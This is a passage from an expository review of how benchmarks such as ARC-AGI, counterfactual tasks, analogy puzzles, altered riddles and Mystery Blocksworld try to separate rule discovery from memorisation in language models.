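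A third pair in which 0 6 0 becomes 0 6 6 would exclude filling the whole row as a general rule, but it would still allow a rule in which magenta extends to the right and green fills its row. People reject that rule as contrived, although it fits every example. As with the examples of the operator ○, the solver has to judge which rule a person would have meant, so a wrong answer may come from a different preference rather than a failure to find a rule. Allowing two attempts reduces this problem because a solver can submit both 3 3 3 and 0 3 3.

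Some systems make the preference explicit. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program without neural networks that searches for short descriptions of the examples and keeps many candidate answers, weighted by probability. A preference for short descriptions counts against the rule that treats green and magenta differently, but it doesn't settle whether to fill the row or extend the cell, because the length of each description depends on the operations the programmers supplied.

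A correct output can also come from the wrong rule. If the new input had its green cell at the left edge, both rules would give the same grid. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a solver can reuse its inferred rule on closely related problems, instead of relying on a single output.

### The first two versions

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained hard for AI for about five years, though some required nothing like reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, recounts this history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best score rose to 53.5% through test-time training, in which a system trains further on the examples of the puzzle it is about to solve. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid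 progress. According to the foundation, language models that answer without a long chain of thought still did poorly in March 2026.

CompressARC, a small system described by Chollet and colleagues, separates discovery from recall unusually well because it starts with random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It had no earlier training data from which to recall a solution or a practised method, although its designers did build assumptions about grids into the network.

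ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but used puzzles that require several steps or the interaction of several rules. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle, up from about 30. Two people took the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers recruited more than 400 untrained people, showed each puzzle to between two and ten of them, and kept a puzzle only if at least two solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by some people, but a typical person would not necessarily solve them all, despite the slogan "easy for humans".

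This screening also reduces ambiguity, because if two people independently produce the designer's answer, the intended rule is probably one that people find natural. Models therefore score higher for sharing human preferences as well as for finding patterns.

### Evidence that models knew the format

Both versions use hidden puzzles for official scores, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. But Chollet and colleagues found signs that models had become familiar with the format. They gave Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or assigning colours to the numbers. Its chain of thought included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI uses these colours for 3 and 6.

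The model is unlikely to have guessed the colours by luck. It also did not get them from the standard colour codes for computer terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. The colour names show that a puzzle presented as new had a form the model could recognise, but not that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, since many ARC-AGI puzzles have been public since 2019.

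Familiarity with the puzzle format could help a model even if every hidden puzzle is unique. A developer can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that millions of such puzzles could cover the range of possible rules so densely that the test would require little adaptation. In Chollet's terms, the developer would have obtained the skill through data. The organisers believe something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, but they cannot say whether it was deliberate. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge they cannot measure how much it raised scores.

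### Games without instructions

The organisers responded with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, which replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win, and must find out by acting. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

The designers banned letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games. They also checked the games against one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that could play both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a more explicit test of novelty than most benchmarks have, but it compares the games only with each other, not with a model's training data.

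The hidden games also deliberately have harder and more varied rules than the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every hidden one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are called "semi-private" because the organisers use them to test commercial models through the developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leakage. The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games.

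Scoring depends on the number of actions as well as on success, which penalises a player that tries everything until something works. If a person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a limited bonus for using fewer actions than the person. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight.

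To set the baseline h, the organisers had ten members of the public play each candidate game for the first time, and kept the game only if at least two completed every level. They tested 486 people in all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is a demanding standard for a model to match.

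### Scores and costs in late 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. On levels it completed, it usually needed fewer actions than people did. At its highest reasoning effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

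Top scores on the older versions are also close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for several models and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6.2. Entries to the annual competition have to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the competition's hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. Under the organisers' Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The table gives ARC-AGI-3 scores in per cent.

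| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the Standard harness, at 81.2%. OpenAI had already described this effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder, a news site, quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

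Both columns use the same games, so the novelty of the rules can't explain the gap. Much of the gap reflects an auxiliary demand, deciding what to write down before the rest disappears. Reasoning effort also mattered much less once the model could keep its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including none, with the Provider Adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness.

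The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the semi-private set still has the 55 games it had at release. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. For ARC-AGI-2, the latest cost figures in Chollet and colleagues' report are from 2025. The competition winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% at $31 per puzzle when an outside program made it repeatedly check and revise its solutions.

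### Search, perception and practice

The rising price of extra accuracy points to a difficulty with all discovery tests. A solver can compensate for poor guesses by making more of them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program with no training that kept a map of the game states it had visited and systematically explored untried actions. It completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games, far more than the language models of the time.

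ARC-AGI-3 penalises this kind of search because it counts every move, but it does not count reasoning steps or computations that leave the game unchanged. A model that has worked out some of the rules can therefore test thousands of plans internally and play only the best one. In a separate test where it could run code, GPT-6 Astra built tools for this, including a program for solving mazes and another for predicting how patrols move. Its low action count shows that it learned from few interactions with the game, which is the kind of experience Chollet wanted to measure, but it may still have considered many possibilities.

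Perception is another possible confound. A person sees a coloured picture, while a model may receive a list of numbers in which vertically adjacent cells are 64 places apart. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) states this view in its title. The organisers reply that perception is not the limiting factor in ARC-AGI-3, citing Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. But the Duke harness lets the model run code on its record of past grids, so the code may have read what the model could not read alone. The later scores of GPT-6 Astra, which did not have that code sandbox, are better evidence that a current model can read the grids.

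In the older puzzles, as in CL-bench, a model can find the correct rule and still be marked wrong, because marking is strict and one wrong cell among the 900 in a full-sized grid makes the answer incorrect. To find out where models go wrong in the newer games, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and used AI agents to compare the models' reasoning with it.

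A high score does not necessarily show that a system discovered the rules. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 100% is for the public games, where the organisers had already shown that a program can score 100% by replaying human moves. The semi-private results are much stronger evidence of rule discovery, because a model is unlikely to have stored solutions to hidden games, and random play almost never completes their later levels. Astra also wrote notes describing each game's mechanics in its own compact notation, which is direct evidence that it had worked out rules.

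ARC Prize treats the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but its analysis does not establish whether Astra's training included similar games. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from recalling answers, but a developer could still generate thousands of other games in the same format for training. The organisers are already preparing a fourth version of the test, which Faisal says will test the creation of new ideas.

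### Real languages that few people know

Other tests take their hidden rules from linguistics contests. The benchmarks Linguini (2024) and IOLBench (2025) use questions from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In a typical problem, the solver sees words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, then has to produce new translations.

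Swahili is too widely spoken for such a contest, but it can show how the problems work. Suppose a problem states that *ninasoma* means "I am reading", *unasoma* means "you are reading" and *ninapika* means "I am cooking". The solver can infer that *nina-* marks "I am" and *una-* marks "you are", and so translate "you are cooking" as *unapika*. The examples contain everything the solver needs, but a Swahili speaker could answer without them.

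A little-known language makes this shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out. Linguists publish grammars and dictionaries of languages with few speakers, and some are online. Knowing a related language can also help. A solver who knows Zulu, for example, will expect the start of a Swahili verb to show who is acting. The Olympiad publishes its past problems with solutions, so a model may have trained on the answer to the exact question. An invented language has no speakers, no dictionary and, at first, no published solutions, though its inventor may have borrowed a real language's grammar.

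Removing the examples would have the same limit as KOR-Bench's questions-only test, because it would not show how much partial knowledge of the language helps when the examples are present. LINGOLY-TOO addresses this by respelling the languages so that a model is less likely to recognise them.

Prior knowledge makes high scores on these problems harder to interpret than low ones. No model tested for Linguini in 2024 reached 25%, so recall cannot have supplied many correct answers. Most of today's reasoning models are newer, and if one did well on the original problems, its score could reflect better rule discovery, more knowledge of the languages or familiarity with the published solutions.

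## Familiar tasks with one condition changed

Paired tests estimate the effect of familiarity by giving a model a task in its usual form and again with one condition changed. The difference between the two scores is the novelty gap. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) contains the best-known set of these tests, including addition in base 9.

### One function under two sets of conditions

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w:

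f_w(x) = y

When the task is addition, x is the pair of numbers and w includes the number base. The default conditions are those that most written examples of the task assume, such as base 10. The altered conditions differ in one respect, but the function stays the same.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so the right-hand column, 7 + 2, gives 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which also gives 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 becomes 25, 62 becomes 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9.

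A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while one that has mainly stored base 10 results should do much worse in base 9. Renaming the plus sign would not cause this drop, because every stored result would still be correct.

A model could also score low in base 9 because it missed the instruction to use that base. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each task. For number bases, they asked for the whole number that follows a given one. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9, so a model that answers 20 has registered the change. If it passes the check but still fails at addition, it probably did not fail because it misread the prompt.

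The check is harder to design for some tasks. One pair of tasks uses ThonPy, an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The check asks for the item at position 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. To answer, a model must work out the output of a small program without running it, so a wrong answer might come from weak programming skills rather than a misunderstanding of ThonPy.

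### Eleven tasks and their gaps

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. They told it to think step by step in every task except program writing. Where a task had several altered conditions, the table gives the range of results.

| Task | Altered condition | Default | Altered | Comprehension check |
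|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | 90–100 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | Lists numbered from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | same check |
| Finding the subject and verb | English in another word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
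| Locating objects | Compass directions swapped or rotated | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing with code | Object upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87–99 |
| Guitar chords | Some strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Recalling notes of a melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| The card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

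GPT-4 did worse under every altered condition, even though it nearly always passed the check. The clearest case is chess, where GPT-4 always gave the knights' and bishops' new positions correctly but judged whether openings were legal barely better than chance, which was 50% because half of the openings were legal. The other models often failed the checks as well, so their drops in score are harder to interpret. Claude 1.3, for example, scored 98.7% on addition in base 10 and 0.9% in base 9, but it also named the next number in base 9 correctly only 47.5% of the time.

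The program-writing figures cover 53 of the 164 problems, where an ordinary Python solution would fail under the new numbering. Over all 164, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 68.2%. This smaller drop understates the effect, because a model could ignore the new numbering on the other problems and still pass.

GPT-4 also did better when the altered condition was fairly common. It was more accurate in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best with drop D, a popular alternative. Swapping north and south reduced its accuracy less than the other changes of direction did, perhaps because some plotting libraries draw the vertical axis upside down. Wu and colleagues call this pattern a "memorization-like effect". The gaps may also underestimate the effect of novelty, because the training data probably included examples of many altered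 conditions.

GPT-4 did not seem to be only reciting, since it beat chance on most tasks under the altered conditions, and models that did well on the default version generally did well on the altered one too. Adding 16 solved additions to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. So the model could often carry out the altered procedure, but not reliably from the instruction alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

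### The condition of equal difficulty

The novelty gap measures reliance on familiar conditions only if the altered version is not inherently harder. Wu and colleagues state this requirement when they introduce the design, but later concede that they could not always meet it and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10. The comprehension check does not address this problem, because a solver can understand a condition perfectly and still find it harder to work under.

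SET shows how a small change can make a task harder. Each card has a colour, shape, shading and number, and in a valid set of three cards each attribute must be the same on all three or different on all three. Any two cards therefore determine the third, so the solver knows which card to look for. Under the altered rule, exactly two of the three numbers must match. If the first two cards have the numbers 1 and 2, the third may have either, so the solver must look for two possible cards. This extra step could explain some of GPT-4's drop from 100% to 61%.

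The difficulty can also depend on the method. A musician who wants a melody's fifth note in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues reply that a model that needs this extra step is already relying on the familiar key. That is a reasonable description of the model, but it changes the conclusion, because a model that recalls a melody and transposes it correctly is reasoning about the altered condition. Its score may be lower because the extra step adds a chance of error.

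Addition allows the same kind of detour. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-8 addition into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the sum back. A solver that works this way does the whole default task plus the conversions. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses Wu and colleagues' addition prompt. One of its sample responses converts 66 and 50 from base 7 to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83 and converts that back to 146. Another adds the columns directly in base 7.

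Difficulty and memorisation can have similar effects on accuracy as numbers get longer. When Wu and colleagues moved from two-digit to four-digit addition, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation. But accuracy also falls faster when a procedure is less reliable, because errors accumulate. If doubling the number of columns only doubled the chances to fail, base 9 accuracy would fall from 38.6% to 0.386 × 0.386, or 14.9%, very close to the 14.6% GPT-4 scored. In the other bases, accuracy fell further than this calculation predicts, so accumulated errors do not explain everything.

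People might also do worse under the altered conditions. Wu and colleagues accept that this is likely when time is short, but they expect people to manage the altered tasks if they have ample time to reason and revise. They borrow linguists' distinction between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they do on a given occasion, and acknowledge that their prompts may not have given the models enough room to show competence. Their claim about people is a hypothesis. If people with enough time do equally well on both versions, the altered task is probably not much harder for a general reasoner; otherwise, the models' gap is much weaker evidence of recitation.

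### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The comparison with people comes from a dispute about analogy puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study how people see likenesses. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher on average than 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

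Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that letter-sequence puzzles appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned them there. They put the alphabet in a random order, beginning x y l k w b, and printed it above each puzzle. They also moved some letters two places instead of one, so that x y l k became x y l b. With both changes, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six puzzle types. GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which only require deleting or rearranging the given letters.

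Webb had expected the altered puzzles to be much harder for people too. Hodel and West tested this with 121 undergraduates, whose accuracy stayed high and similar across the versions. They also checked whether GPT-3 understood each change, using a lenient threshold of at least 30% of its original accuracy, but GPT-3 still fell below it on one puzzle type.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with an ordered list of symbols. They tested 263 people as well as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets and did about equally well in each. GPT-3 averaged 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%, and both did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The contrast between people and models was weaker on complex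 puzzles, which people also found hard. When a puzzle combined three further complications, such as reversed order or distracting letters, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

Changing the alphabet did not make the simplest puzzles noticeably harder for people, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' decline on them. The change could still have made the puzzles harder for a language model in some way that has little to do with analogy.

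### Counting as an auxiliary demand

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, which requires counting, and language models count poorly. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, and the low scores would not show an inability to see analogies.

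One of their opponents' puzzles illustrates the conversion. In the shuffled alphabet, b f z t changes to b f z n, and the solver must change p d i c in the same way. The letters b, f, z and t are in positions 6, 7, 8 and 9, and n is in position 10, so the last letter moves one place forward. The letter c is in position 24 and s is in 25, so the answer is p d i s. Once a solver has the positions, the puzzle reduces to the familiar pattern of consecutive numbers.

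To test their explanation, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They did not tell it to use code, but it usually did to find the letters' positions. They gave it 60 puzzles in which letters moved one place and 60 in which letters moved two. They compared it with 99 people on the first kind and 97 others on the second, and found no significant difference. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people. In 46% of its unexpected answers, the version with code had followed another valid rule, much as people do.

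This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles with help, but the experiment does not isolate counting. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it worked without code, but with code it had no such instruction and usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the written steps. The samples are also small. If a model scores 75% on 60 puzzles, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so there could be a real difference even where the result is "no significant difference". Code can also do part of the reasoning as well as the counting, which is also a problem in programming tests that allow models to use tools.

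Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. To solve the example above, a solver only needs to see that n follows t in the printed alphabet, then find what follows c. Their comprehension checks asked for this same information. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It also always named the previous letter correctly when no moved letters were involved, and did so 97% of the time when they were. Even if a puzzle required four lookups, each with a 97% chance of success, GPT-4 would get all four right about 89% of the time, so failure to find neighbouring letters cannot explain an average of 45.2%.

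A second experiment by Lewis and Mitchell uses digits instead of alphabets. Webb and colleagues had also tested GPT-3 on three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver fills in the missing bottom-right cell. Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random cell. People scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the altered ones, while GPT-4 fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a test grid, so it had understood the format. Counting letters cannot explain this drop, but another auxiliary demand might. A model that writes from left to right can continue the pattern when the gap comes last, but it must use cells after the gap when the gap comes earlier.

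In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared models with children aged seven to nine. Both groups attempted the same simple letter puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an ordered list of symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
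| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o outscored the children in the Latin alphabet but fell well behind them with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models directly for neighbouring letters. All four models had more trouble finding a letter two places away than one place away, which gives the counting explanation some support. But Claude 3.5 did well on these questions in all three alphabets, and its accuracy on the analogies still fell.

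In these comparisons, people could take several steps before answering, but the models had to answer at once. Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's answer to ten tokens, and Lewis and Mitchell cut off GPT-4's answers as soon as it closed the bracket around its string. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work. The results apply to these models when they answer at once, which is also how Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 in 2023. They do not show what the models could do if they wrote out the steps.

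*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline in Llama 3.1 70B, which became less accurate as the alphabet departed further from its usual order. If the model used the memorised order wherever it still applied, one would expect a gradual decline. Both sides of the dispute could accept that explanation, but they disagree about whether the remaining errors reflect weak counting or weak analogy. The code experiment changed too much at once to settle the question.

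### Riddles with the trick removed

Another way to deal with unequal difficulty is to make the altered version easier. If a model then does worse on it, extra difficulty cannot be the reason. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

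Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted both versions of each riddle ten times. A group of 100 adults attempted six riddles each, three original and three altered, with no time limit. Removing the trick lowered the models' success rate from 84.9% to 50.7% and raised people's from 50.5% to 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

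Fascendini and colleagues then measured memory with a completion test like the one that exposed the leaked MATH-500 questions. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the completion score multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the twin. For example, an 85% chance of solving the original would rise to about 89%, and a 50% chance of solving the twin would fall to about 43%.

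If memorised riddles were just easier riddles, their twins should not have become harder. The opposite effects suggest that the model retrieves the old answer and gives it where it no longer applies, which a novelty gap alone cannot show. The evidence is still a correlation, and the most memorised riddles are also the most famous. A famous riddle may have a more recognisable form, which could lead the model to search for a trick even if it has not stored the exact text.

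Memorising a riddle does not always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered ones and Claude only 34.6%. The wording may also encourage the error, since asking how something is possible suggests that it is puzzling. Fascendini and colleagues reduced this problem by accepting any answer that logically resolved the question, even one with an unnecessary trick.

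None of the nine models used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore shows that leading models of early 2026 often gave the familiar answer when they responded quickly. It does not show whether they would have accounted for the changed condition if they had reasoned for longer.

### Repeats with newer and reasoning models

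More reasoning does not always help a model apply a changed condition. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered classic puzzles so that they had trivial solutions. One was the puzzle that introduced the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month. In the altered version the pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model considered the literal reading but dismissed it as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci growth. In this case the chain of thought shows that the model had read the altered condition and overruled it, so a comprehension check would miss the failure.

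Some small models also show large gaps after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers and is used to produce reasoning models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two such models on questions whose premises contradict what the models had learned. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on the contradictory ones. A model with 3 billion scored 64.2% and 36.0%. The paper attributes the drop to recitation, citing the models' chains of thought. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the comparison is again valid only if the two sets of questions are equally hard.

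The gap between familiar and unfamiliar number bases has closed in at least one experiment. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on problems in different bases. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved every problem, even when the researchers replaced the letters with random tokens, so their success probably did not depend on familiar symbols. The problems differed from the addition problems Wu and colleagues used, and harder ones might still reveal a difference between bases. But the results show that trouble with unfamiliar bases was not a fixed limit of language models, since GPT-4o was not trained as a reasoning model.

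Nobody seems to have repeated all 11 tasks on the leading reasoning models of late 2026, so the number of original gaps that remain is unknown. A repeat would need to collect more than one answer per problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has a suitable design for arithmetic. It compares base 7 with base 10 on numbers of one to ten digits, states the carrying rule in the base-7 prompt and samples 32 answers to each problem. With that many answers, a researcher can distinguish a model that never finds the answer in base 7 from one that finds it but makes more mistakes than in base 10. Only the first would suggest that the model lacks a procedure for the altered task.

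## The same problem under unfamiliar names

A model may do worse in base 9 or in a shuffled alphabet simply because the altered task is harder. A structure-preserving disguise is meant to avoid this problem by changing a task's names or spelling but not its solution steps. If accuracy still drops, either the model has lost familiar wording that helped it draw on memory, or the disguise itself has made the task harder. For example, a random string may be hard to copy, and an ordinary word in a new role may suggest its old meaning.

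### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle with a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The solver sees a starting arrangement and a goal, and has to list actions that lead from one to the other. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports early results on this puzzle and on a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. The idea came from Drew McDermott, who had created an earlier "Mystery" puzzle for planning programs. The "deceptive" disguise uses unrelated English words:

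| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
| Stack one block on another | Overcome |
| Unstack one block from another | Feast |
| The block has nothing on top of it | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | Craves |

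The prompt also states what each action requires and changes. Attacking an object, for example, requires Province, Planet and Harmony, and produces Pain.

In a problem from *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), object a craves b and b craves c, while d stands alone. The goal is for a to crave d and c to crave a. One solution is to feast a from b, overcome a from d, feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from a. A solver can find this plan by checking the stated conditions, without identifying the objects as blocks.

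A "randomised" disguise replaces words with strings of letters and digits. According to *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 deceptive problems and 12 of 600 randomised ones, far below its results on ordinary Blocksworld. The paper concludes that GPT-4's success on the ordinary version was probably due to pattern matching, since changing the names should not affect reasoning. But the disguise itself could also have made the problems harder.

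*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) provides clearer evidence of interference from memory. After further training on planning problems under their usual names, a model produced no valid plans for disguised Blocksworld. It tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions instead of those in the prompt.

Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks for each of eight planning puzzles. Some of their Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks, while *PlanBench* used at most five. To disguise the tasks, they replaced every action, property and object name with a random string. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

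| Model | All 360, plain | All 360, disguised | Blocksworld (45), plain | Blocksworld (45), disguised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

The best conventional planning program, which is unaffected by names, solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of that on the disguised version, where the names were meaningless. Meaningless names therefore no longer prevent the strongest models from doing well, though all five models solved fewer tasks overall with them.

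Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld and three other puzzles from their structure despite the new names, so it could still have recalled a standard method for them. It never recognised the remaining four. With the new names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognised puzzles and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, its score should have fallen more on the puzzles it didn't recognise.

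The disguise also made Gemini 3.1 Pro reason for longer, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of the remaining gap may come from running out of tokens. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li found a similar effect in mathematics. Renaming the terms in a set of exercises for the proof checker Lean increased the time every tested model took.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) measures how the effect grows as more of the actions and properties in the same 40 Blocksworld problems are renamed. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% with the usual names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. Renaming did not change the length of the shortest possible plan for each problem.

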